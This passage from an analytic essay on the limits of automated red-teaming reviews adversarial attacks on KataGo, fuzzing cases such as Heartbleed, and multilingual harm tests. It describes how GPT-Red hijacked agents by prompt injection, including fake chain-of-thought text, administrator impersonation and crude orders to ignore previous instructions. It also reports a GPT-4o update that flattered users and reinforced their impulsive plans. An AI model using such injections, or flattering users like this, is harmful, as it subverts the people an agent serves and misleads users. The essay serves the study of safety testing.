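so the test overstates the model's resistance unless S contains its weakest class. They use this to argue for covering the whole taxonomy, but it applies equally to whatever the taxonomy leaves out. Their search tries one sub-technique at a time, for instance, although real attacks often combine several. There are 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 possible triples, so covering every sub-technique singly leaves nearly all the combinations untested.

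If an attacker discovered a thirty-fifth technique and used it in a hundred successful attacks, the success rate would include all hundred. But the labels come from the existing list, so the attacks would be labelled only with the listed techniques they also used. The new technique would not count towards coverage until someone recognised it and added it to the taxonomy.

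## Can a search find failures its designers had not conceived?

A thirty-fifth technique, missing from the taxonomy, would be an unforeseen *cause* of a failure that the testers had already defined, whereas an unforeseen *kind* of failure is a bad result that nobody has described.

Suppose the shop's chatbot promises a refund to anyone who complains in rhyme, a trigger the tester never considered. A search that can generate verse may find this failure, because the scan for "we will refund you" catches the promise regardless of what prompted it. But the scan would miss a reply that disclosed another customer's address. In the notation used earlier, q(K and D) can be above zero, however small, for an unconceived cause of failure, but it may be exactly zero for an unconceived kind of failure, because D contains only what someone thought to mark.

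The premise that a search inherits its designers' concepts could be about the causes of failure or the kinds of failure. It is easier to test for causes, because in some cases everyone agreed on what counted as a failure before the search began.

### A superhuman Go program and a weak opponent

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround the most territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead through possible continuations. It can examine from one to many millions of positions before each move, counted as *visits*.

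In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so that it could not learn from its losses. The adversary began with a random network and trained only on its own moves, since training on KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved.

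The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it, even hopeless ones. Most human players would have treated those stones as dead and given KataGo the win, so even in Go, failure has to be defined carefully. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

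They trained another adversary against this patched version. It used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training, and it won by an entirely different method that worked equally well without the patch. These are its results against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
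| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

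People could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. *Human games*, the project's page of game records, lists 14 successes in 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The strategy worked against other programs too, including Leela Zero, which Pelrine beat in six of nine games at 4,096 visits. The adversary had therefore found a weakness that a person could understand and use, not just a lucky sequence of moves.

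### Why self-play had missed it

KataGo's self-play was also a search for ways to beat KataGo. It could play any legal move, scored games by the same rules as the adversary's search, and had about seven times as much compute. The two searches differed mainly in which games they tended to play, so the case comes close to isolating search bias.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, guesses that the network judges a group by something like following it in every direction and counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A large loop has no ends, so the network may count the same liberties repeatedly. If the loop has six liberties and the count goes round three times, the total is eighteen, and a group in serious danger looks safe. Wu estimates that this faulty method works in more than 99.9 per cent of ordinary games, and that when it fails the group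 often survives anyway. Training by self-play would therefore have put very little pressure on the network to correct this weakness.

Wu had known for a couple of years that programs of this type misjudged looping groups, and he describes the adversary as the first automated attempt to play for them. Wang and colleagues' search found this known weakness with winning as its only objective, and nothing in the search's design referred to loops. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used such programs heavily for years.

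But search bias may not be the whole explanation. In every game of self-play, one copy of KataGo loses, so a loss alone isn't evidence of a flaw. Wang and colleagues looked for a loss to an opponent that took little compute to train and that weak players could beat. Self-play is also meant to improve the program, not to report its failures. Some dangerous loops could have come up in training without KataGo learning enough from them. Or the design of its network might have made loops unusually hard to learn.

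In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo's weakness came from its convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points in many small steps. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge large groups badly for this reason. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program that used a vision transformer instead, which doesn't work through neighbouring points in this way. After some further training, an adversary still beat it in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a loop, so convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation, because a program that only plays an equal that reasons the same way may never have to correct a mistake they share. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

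### Defences and renewed attacks

Once KataGo's developers knew about the loops, they began training on them in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a defended network, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different loop.

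Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more of these positions. They also tried a more systematic defence, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo could beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but still lost to new ones.

| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's wins |
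|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of defence | Loop around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of defence | Long, thin loop | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from FAR.AI, which carried out the research, reports that the first attack in the table won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The last attack became nearly useless once the program searched further ahead. But that attack needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to develop the program it beat, and the gift attack needed about 6 per cent.

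In the gift attack, which does not involve loops, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back immediately. But in these games the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a signal that marks the forbidden moves, so few people would have thought to look for this mistake.

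The search's starting point probably made a new cause of failure easier to reach, but didn't guarantee one. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary from an early version of the original one, before it had become good at making loops. The adversary with the long, thin loop started from the same point but still went back to loops.

The various loops look almost the same to a human player and are about equally easy to avoid, but learning to handle one gave KataGo only limited protection against the next. The developers understood the general weakness well enough to explain it to a novice, but they still hadn't removed it after nearly a year and a half of training against it. Whether a search has found one cause or five depends on whose concepts we use to count them, as it did with the twenty wordings of a false promise.

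Nobody understood KataGo's network well enough to predict any of these attacks, but the searches found them using the rules of Go, access to the program, and a lot of computing. New searches kept finding weaknesses that earlier ones had missed, so these experiments give little idea of how many remain.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a similar contest between language models, in which a model called GPT-Red is trained to attack the company's other models, mainly through prompt injection. According to the announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), each training environment has a threat model that specifies what the attacker may control and what counts as a successful attack. People had therefore set the boundaries of the input language and the failure definition before GPT-Red wrote anything.

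In a typical training round described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a defending agent works on an ordinary task, such as answering a question from web pages. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and has a goal such as making the agent send private data elsewhere. It tries attacks on the defender, sees the responses, and submits a final version. The attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, unless automated checks find that the attack broke the rules. The defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing the original task. Both models then learn from the result. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and its training used about as much computing as the company spent on this stage of training for its recent main models.

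OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public red-teaming competition, with scenarios and goals that had not appeared in training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human testers. These figures measure success at goals that the organisers had chosen. Some of the gap comes from repeated trials. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could test its attacks on the defender. They add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

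After training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly marked as a success. This is some evidence that the automated search had covered what those people found. But the human attacks were fixed, and KataGo also learned to beat fixed attacks quite easily. Testing whether people could break GPT-5.6 would require them to try again, this time against GPT-5.6 itself.

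### A new attack with an old result

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a "novel class" of attack. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The attack imitates this text, so the defending model treats the attacker's words as its own earlier conclusions. Early in training, GPT-Red mostly wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions, and the fake reasoning emerged only later. In direct tests, such attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against them before release.

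Wallace and colleagues call the attack "independently novel", meaning that they didn't know of it when GPT-Red found it. Another group of researchers was discovering it at about the same time. GPT-Red therefore found an attack that its designers had not thought of, but that other people could think of without it.

The fake reasoning was a new cause of a known kind of failure. The defending model obeyed an instruction it should have ignored, as it would have after a cruder attack, and the environment had already defined this as a failure. The method also partly resembles older attacks that impersonate a trusted source. In one, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent running a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office to cut an item's price to 50 cents. With fake reasoning, the attacker impersonates the model itself, so a tester who had listed every outside authority an attacker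 might impersonate would still have missed it.

Another of the attackers' tricks was less useful because it exposed a fault in the checker. In one exercise, a model was told not to produce certain symbols, and a program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common. The designers had presumably not expected an ordinary request for Chinese to count as an attack, so the search did go beyond their ideas.

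The variety of GPT-Red's attacks also depended heavily on the defenders it trained against. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as earlier searches had when rewarded for success. Training against many defenders produced more variety, especially when they resisted different attacks, because no single method worked on all of them. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks found against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. However, Wallace and colleagues judge the variety of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading them and give no figure for coverage.

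This fits the evidence from Go, where KataGo had played only against itself. In both cases, the choice of opponent strongly influenced which weaknesses the search exposed, even though neither the legal inputs nor the definition of success had to change. To fix the problem, OpenAI had to understand how attackers behave in training, but not how the defending models work internally.

### A sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

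The third case concerns ordinary software, the FFmpeg library, which many browsers, phones and streaming services use to read and write video. Testers have fuzzed it heavily, watching for crashes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that had been exploitable since 2010 and that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed.

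FFmpeg numbered the parts of each video frame and used one number to mark areas that belonged to no part. If a frame had a very large number of parts, a real part could be given that same number, and the program would then write to memory it should not have changed. Real videos never come near this limit. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a security problem, though not a severe one. FFmpeg has since fixed it with patches from Anthropic.

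PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports Anthropic's claim that automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without anyone noticing the problem. Carlini and colleagues don't explain in their account of the flaw how anyone counted the runs. If the figure is right, tests can cover a line of code millions of times and still miss a flaw in it. The line was harmless on almost every input and failed only on a very unusual frame. If one treats the five million runs as independent draws, the 3/n rule limits the chance of failure to about six in ten million per run. That limit applies to the kinds of files the fuzzers tended to write, not to a file from somebody who knows of the flaw.

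The failure definition was probably not the problem. Programmers have tools that detect this sort of memory error very reliably, and Carlini and colleagues call theirs a "perfect crash oracle". The faulty write also crashes the program, and the fuzzers were searching for crashes.

The input language is harder to rule out. A fuzzer that can generate any file can generate the one that causes the crash, but testers often limit file size to save time, and such a limit might have excluded that file. Search bias is the more likely explanation. A fuzzer that favours new paths through the code, as AFL did in Böhme's week-long run, gets little reward for adding more parts to a frame when each part runs the same code as the last, so it can run the faulty line repeatedly without getting closer to the failure.

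Mythos Preview, by contrast, was essentially asked to find a security vulnerability in the program. It could read the source code, identify possible flaws, and run the program to check them. To stop many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers assigned each one a different file, starting with those Claude had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

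Nobody had told the model to look for two numbers that might coincide, so the people who ran the search had not conceived of this cause. However, programmers already knew of similar mistakes in other software, and an expert who examined the right lines and suspected this kind of mistake could have found it. The discovery shows that a search can produce a useful idea its designers didn't supply, but not that they couldn't have thought of it themselves.

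Unlike the Go adversary, Mythos Preview relied on some understanding of how its target worked, since it could read the code and reason about it. People didn't need to have that understanding before the search began, although they could check the result afterwards. This is modest evidence that an AI system can supply understanding that its human testers lack. But people had written FFmpeg's code in a language meant for human readers, and Mythos Preview had learned from a great deal of human writing. A network that an AI system designed might offer neither advantage.

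### Unconceived kinds of failure

If the inheritance premise means that a search can find only the causes its designers could have described, these cases count heavily against it. The gift attack is perhaps the best counterexample, because Wu already knew about the loops and other researchers knew about the fake reasoning almost at once. Researchers chose to report these successes, so the cases can't show how often a search succeeds in this way, but one clear success is enough to refute a claim that it never does.

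The attacks on KataGo provide much less evidence about whether a search can find new kinds of failure. People also use KataGo to analyse their games, and for them a badly wrong estimate of who is winning is a failure even if KataGo goes on to win. Wang and colleagues' search rewarded the adversary only for winning, so it did not select for such positions. The researchers discovered how wrong KataGo's estimates were only because they decided to go back through the games the search had produced and compare the estimates with the results.

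In the vending-machine test, OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals: to lower a price, to get an expensive new item at a low price, and to cancel another customer's order. An attack that made the agent lie to a customer about an allergy would have achieved none of them. Training also discards GPT-Red's practice runs and scores only its final attack, so an unlisted failure in a practice run doesn't affect what GPT-Red learns to look for.

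Although the FFmpeg search had a broader instruction, Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. This was a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it meant that most of the search effort went into a kind of failure that programmers had defined decades earlier.

A broad definition of failure can make it unclear whether a search has found a new kind of failure or a new cause of a known kind. "KataGo lost the game" covers every way of losing, including ways that nobody has named, so someone could reasonably call a loss through an unnecessary gift a new kind of failure. The argument from lost understanding depends on whether the definition already counts the result as a failure. A loss through a gift is equally easy to detect under either name, because KataGo still loses, but the search won't report a harmful result that the definition doesn't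 count.

None of these experiments was designed to measure how many such results a search misses. To measure this, people could read a random sample of the runs that a search had passed, without seeing the original definition of failure, and count the harmful results that fit no existing category. This would work for runs that readers can judge, such as one containing a false statement about allergies. It would work less well for a thousand pages of an agent's actions whose harm becomes clear only later, or only to someone who understands what the agent was doing.

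## How does the definition of failure limit what a search can report?

Checking the runs a search has passed means deciding, for each one, whether the system behaved as it should, which is often harder to automate than the search itself. For example, someone testing a program that plans delivery rounds can quickly generate a million lists of sixty towns. But to find out whether a proposed round is the shortest possible, the tester needs another program that solves the same problem, and some reason to trust it. The tester can easily check that the round visits every town, but a round that passes this check might still be twice as long as it should be.

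The difficulty of deciding whether a program's behaviour is correct is called the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described it in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, where she called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if using one would be too difficult in practice. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues still considered it less well solved than other parts of test automation. Researchers had made many advances in generating test inputs over nearly four decades, but none of these helped to decide whether the resulting behaviour was correct.

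Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with the *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if every run it accepts is correct, so it misses no failures. It is *complete* if it accepts every correct run, so it raises no false alarms. The check on the delivery rounds is complete, because the shortest round visits every town, but it isn't sound. In general, an oracle can't be both sound and complete. It may also be *partial*, giving no verdict on some runs.

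Of the 694 publications on oracles that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 concern oracles based on a formal specification and 245 concern those derived from something else, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Only 76 concern *implicit oracles*, which check for events, such as crashes, that are signs of trouble in almost any program. Fuzzers usually rely on implicit oracles, so they can try millions of inputs without anyone working out the right output for each.

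The other 56 publications are about reducing the work when a person has to judge the results. The choice of inputs affects how hard that judgement is. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues describe, people judged generated text strings faster and more accurately when the generator had favoured strings that resembled real language. A search that tries stranger inputs to overcome its bias may therefore make its results harder to judge.

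### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. A version released in March 2012 contained a flaw, later called Heartbleed, that became public only in April 2014. Either side of a connection could check that the other was still there by sending a short "heartbeat" message, whose contents the other side would send back. The message included a figure for its length, but OpenSSL didn't check it. If the figure was too high, the server read past the end of the message and sent back whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, lists Google, Yahoo and Netflix among the affected sites, and mentions a breach at an American hospital company that exposed the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients.

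Fuzzers are good at finding programs that fail to check their inputs, but the usual ones missed Heartbleed. According to Wheeler, this is because they mostly look for crashes. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory often crashes, but one that only reads past the end usually keeps running. A fuzzer could have sent a harmful heartbeat, received a reply containing private data, and recorded a normal run.

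Address Sanitizer, first released in 2012, adds checks that stop a program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This turns an over-read into a crash, which a fuzzer already counts as a failure. Wheeler reports that Christopher Celi of NIST, the US standards institute, tested this by running a vulnerable version of OpenSSL with the tool switched on. An ordinary heartbeat message caused no trouble, but a harmful one stopped the program, with a report that it had tried to read 65,535 bytes. Without the tool, the program would normally have replied to the same message, so the tool changed what counted as a failure.

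Celi already knew which message to send, whereas Boeck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tested whether a search could find such a message. He combined the fuzzer AFL with Address Sanitizer and tried to use as little of his knowledge of the flaw as possible. After about six hours, AFL produced an input that made OpenSSL's heartbeat code read about 32 kilobytes more than it should have.

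Boeck also had to widen the input language. At the time AFL could supply only files, but heartbeats travel over a network, so he wrote a small program that passed messages between two copies of OpenSSL and let him replace any message with a file. He reports no comparison run without Address Sanitizer, so we can't tell from his experiment alone how much the new definition of failure contributed. It was probably essential, because over-reads rarely cause crashes. He adds that when Heartbleed became public, AFL was barely known and harder to combine with Address Sanitizer.

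More thorough checking also slows the search. By Boeck's figures, Address Sanitizer makes a program about 1.8 times slower, while an older checker, Valgrind, makes it about 20 times slower. Valgrind can also detect Heartbleed, but six hours of fuzzing with Address Sanitizer would have taken nearly three days with Valgrind. A tester with limited time may have to choose between trying more inputs and checking each run more thoroughly.

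Heartbleed was an over-read, a kind of failure programmers already knew about, and Wheeler notes that many tools checked specifically for this family of errors. The usual fuzzing of OpenSSL didn't include a check that would have caught one. A Google engineer found the flaw in March 2014 by reading the source code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later, using a fuzzer with a new extension.

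Address Sanitizer would not have caught another well-known flaw from the same year because the flaw did not involve misuse of memory. Apple's software accepted some invalid security certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. A test could detect this only if it included the rule that the software must reject bad certificates. Wheeler points out that programmers tend to test whether good inputs work and forget to test whether bad ones fail.

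### Definitions made from a model's own replies

Language models have no equivalent of a memory error, which counts as a failure in nearly every case. Early automated searches mostly relied on an existing classifier, as DeepMind's search for offensive replies did. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that if a program can already recognise the failure, a developer can use it to filter the model's training data or its replies, and searching adds little. This objection is too strong, since filters make mistakes and a developer may want to know what causes the failure. But testers do often start with only a vague idea of what they are looking for.

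Casper and colleagues divided the work into three stages. In the *explore* stage, they collected many of the model's outputs, grouped similar ones, and took equal numbers from each group. This can make rare behaviour much easier to notice. If one reply in 10,000 discloses an address, a reader who picks replies at random will probably never see one. If those replies form one of 100 groups, they make up one in 100 of the sampled replies. This works only if the grouping puts them together, which depends on the measure of similarity.

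In the *establish* stage, people read the sample, chose a set of labels and applied them, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labelled sample. In the *exploit* stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompts whose replies the classifier would mark as failures, with a bonus for variety.

The main experiment looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. The researchers planned to label statements true or false by common knowledge, but after reading a sample they added a "neither" label for statements such as "Rainforests are amazing places." Two people labelled each of 20,000 statements. The researchers then compared a classifier trained on these labels with one trained on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims.

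| Source of the definition | Marked false before the attack | Marked false during the attack | Typical replies during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels for GPT-3's own statements | 30% | 74% | Political claims that resemble misinformation |
| Existing collection of claims | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text that is neither true nor false |

The search that used the existing definition scored higher but produced less useful results. It had learned to produce text that the classifier wrongly marked as false. A search that optimises for a definition will exploit the cases the definition gets wrong as readily as the ones it gets right, so a classifier that works well on ordinary text can fail badly once a search is trained against it.

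Both attack figures are based on the classifiers' own outputs, so they don't measure how many replies were really false. The researchers judged actual falsehood by reading examples, and some replies that counted as successes with the new labels are too garbled to be true or false. Hardly any of the labelled statements concerned politics. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned something general about falsehood, but the search might also have found a topic on which the classifier was often wrong.

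The experiment showed that people can improve a definition of failure by reading what a model produces, but not that they can discover an unforeseen kind of failure, because Casper and colleagues were looking for falsehoods from the start. They asked GPT-3 for interesting facts and discarded the 15 per cent of replies least like factual claims, so other kinds of harm were unlikely to turn up. They leave to future work the case in which testers have no prior idea of the failure.

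### Searching a list and extending it

Several recent comparisons have found that automated red-teaming finds more vulnerabilities than people do, faster and for less money. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that these comparisons measure how efficiently a tester searches a list of harms that developers fixed in advance, and give no information about harms missing from the list. In his view, they therefore don't support the conclusion some readers draw, that human testers are becoming unnecessary. He proposes measuring search efficiency separately from the rate at which testers add new categories of harm to the list.

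Suppose developers list twenty harms and score a search by how many of them it finds. A program finds all twenty in an hour, while a person finds six in a week, along with two that aren't on the list. The program scores 100 per cent and the person 30 per cent, although only the person found harms the developers hadn't already thought of.

Gaikwad argues that automated methods can't close this gap on their own. They vary prompts and search known categories, but noticing a missing category usually requires familiarity with the place where the harm occurs. He supports this with examples from cryptography and medicine.

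For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weaknesses in human procedures, and almost none from breaking the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later found ways to recover a secret key by measuring how long a device took or how much current it used, and to break a system by provoking hardware errors.

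The US Food and Drug Administration kept women of childbearing potential out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the problem fifteen years earlier.

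In each case, a test was valid for what it checked but left out something important. Still, people mostly didn't need a new definition of failure to see what had gone wrong.

| Case | Failure that people already recognised | What the tests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | Theft of money | Faulty installation and human procedures |
| Secret keys | An attacker learns the key | Timing, electrical current and hardware errors |
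| Drug trials | Wrong doses and harmful side effects | Most women who could have children |
| Pulse oximeters | A wrong oxygen reading | Many people with darker skin |

The omissions in these precedents concern causes or inputs. Oximeter manufacturers already had a definition of a wrong reading, and testing on a wider range of people would have exposed the error under that definition. The precedents therefore support Gaikwad's advice to bring in outsiders better than they support his claim about missing categories of harm.

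Gaikwad's own experiment has the same limitation. He sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to Llama 3.1 8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He excluded 25 requests about copyright and used a small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, to label the replies to the other 75. It marked none of the English replies as unsafe, but it marked 35 of the 375 replies in the other languages (9.3 per cent) as unsafe, with between five and eight in each language.

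The difference is unlikely to be chance. If each of the 35 unsafe labels were equally likely to fall on any of the 450 replies, the probability that none would fall on an English reply would be about 0.13 per cent. This calculation treats the replies as independent, although the same 75 requests appear in every language. Comparing English with one other language at a time avoids this repetition across translations. Even for Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe labels, the probability that all five would fall on Tagalog replies and none on English ones is about 3 per cent.

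The cause of the difference is less clear. Gaikwad acknowledges he can't separate unsafe behaviour from translation errors, classifier mistakes, or the model's limited training in these languages. A second translation system gave some reassurance about the translations, but nobody similarly checked the labels. The classifier marked six of the 25 Yoruba replies in one group of requests as unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker has read them. Gaikwad suggests treating the results as a lower bound because people who write in their own language use slang and local references that translation removes. But if the classifier wrongly marked many safe replies as unsafe, the real rates could be lower than those reported.

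Even if every label is right, the experiment changed the input language and kept HarmBench's harms. In the shop chatbot example, this is like finding a refund promise in reply to a message in Portuguese, which the tester would have recognised in English too. The experiment found nothing like the disclosure of another customer's address, which the tester hadn't defined as a failure. Because a program did the translating and labelling, the results also show that automation can find failures outside English once somebody thinks of adding other languages.

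Gaikwad cites other work that comes closer to his claim, including UbuntuGuard, a benchmark based on queries by 155 African experts in various fields. He reports that its results showed English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. A direct test would have an automated search and local testers examine the same model, then count how many harms each found that were not on the original list. Gaikwad accepts that his argument would fail if a search confined to an English-centred list found such local harms as often as people who know the place.

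Developers can also extend the list after release, as users report problems. Gaikwad thinks this helps, but expects it to favour people whose complaints reach the developers. Databases of AI incidents, for instance, draw mostly on news in English. Filling these gaps often requires knowledge about people, such as what a local euphemism means or which public office a scam imitates. Testers could have that knowledge without understanding how the model works internally, even if an AI system had designed the model.

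### Errors by the judge

A good definition can still give wrong results if the judge applies it badly. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly marks as failures. The search then reports a rate of

sr + f(1 − r)

Suppose one run in 1,000 is a failure, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly marks 1 per cent of acceptable runs as failures. In 100,000 runs, it catches 90 failures and raises 999 false alarms. The reported failure rate is about eleven times the true one, and only about one in twelve marked runs is a real failure.

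False alarms alone could produce a pattern like the one in Gaikwad's experiment. If the classifier wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of harmless replies in the other five languages and none in English, a perfectly safe model would have produced similar results. The grading errors in OpenAI's 2026 work on GPT-Red, such as Chinese characters counted as forbidden symbols, were also false alarms.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of a low failure rate if its judge misses failures. If the judge catches only a share s of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs with nothing marked rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). Casper and colleagues had ChatGPT label the same 20,000 statements as their human labellers. People had marked 22 per cent of the statements as false by common knowledge, and ChatGPT gave the same label to only about 27 per cent of those. If s had that value, the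 limit after a million runs with nothing marked would be 11 in a million instead of three. That model dates from 2023, and current judges are likely to be much better. The human labels were also imperfect, since the two people who read each statement chose the same label only 60.5 per cent of the time.

An average for s can also be misleading. A judge might catch 90% of all failures because it catches every refund promise, and still miss every disclosed address. For disclosed addresses, s is zero, so the runs set no limit on how often they occur. The failures a judge misses may also be minor, as in OpenAI's 2026 replay of its long-running agents.

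Some runs can't be judged as either safe or failed, and a program that has only those two labels may count them as safe. In the copyright requests that Gaikwad excluded, for example, the model would reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. Its Yoruba replies therefore contained no violation, which made it look safer in Yoruba when it was only less capable. The effect on a reported rate can be large. If 400 of 1,000 runs break off before the judge can assess them, and 30 of the other 600 are failures, the failure rate among the assessed runs is 5 per cent. Counting the 400 as safe lowers the rate to 3 per cent, although nobody knows how they would have ended.

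### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update a few days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But nobody had turned this general definition into a test for the release, so none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, was not yet part of the release process.

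Adler, who used to lead some of OpenAI's testing, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but he also asks what such a test would have shown. His question is fair because a test needs a cut-off between sycophancy and ordinary politeness, and the sentence in the Model Spec doesn't give one.

Experienced staff also talked to each new model before its release, and this time some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway, since its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted those results over the people whose job was to catch what the tests missed.

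However, the warning was vague. The testers were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none had explicitly reported sycophancy. A company that delayed a release whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI had a sign that something was wrong but no measurement that could identify the problem, so it's hard to say how much better a careful decision-maker would have done at the time.

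The trial with users made matters worse. People tend to like agreement, so sycophancy can raise the scores that the trial measured. A test based on users' approval may therefore count a more sycophantic model as an improvement, and running it on more users would only increase confidence in the wrong result. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the problem.

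A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the release. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) points out that concerns about a model's general behaviour and personality couldn't block a launch the way tests for catastrophic harm could. Even OpenAI's evaluations of deception and false statements served more to track progress than to block launches. The company has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch and to add tests for sycophancy. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing each other's models for sycophancy by that summer.

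OpenAI noticed the problem within days of the release, once it could see how people were using the model. The product was widely used, ordinary users could recognise the failure, and the company could withdraw the update. Users wouldn't report a failure they couldn't see, and withdrawing an update would come too late if the failure had done irreversible damage before anyone reported it.

### The Hugging Face incident

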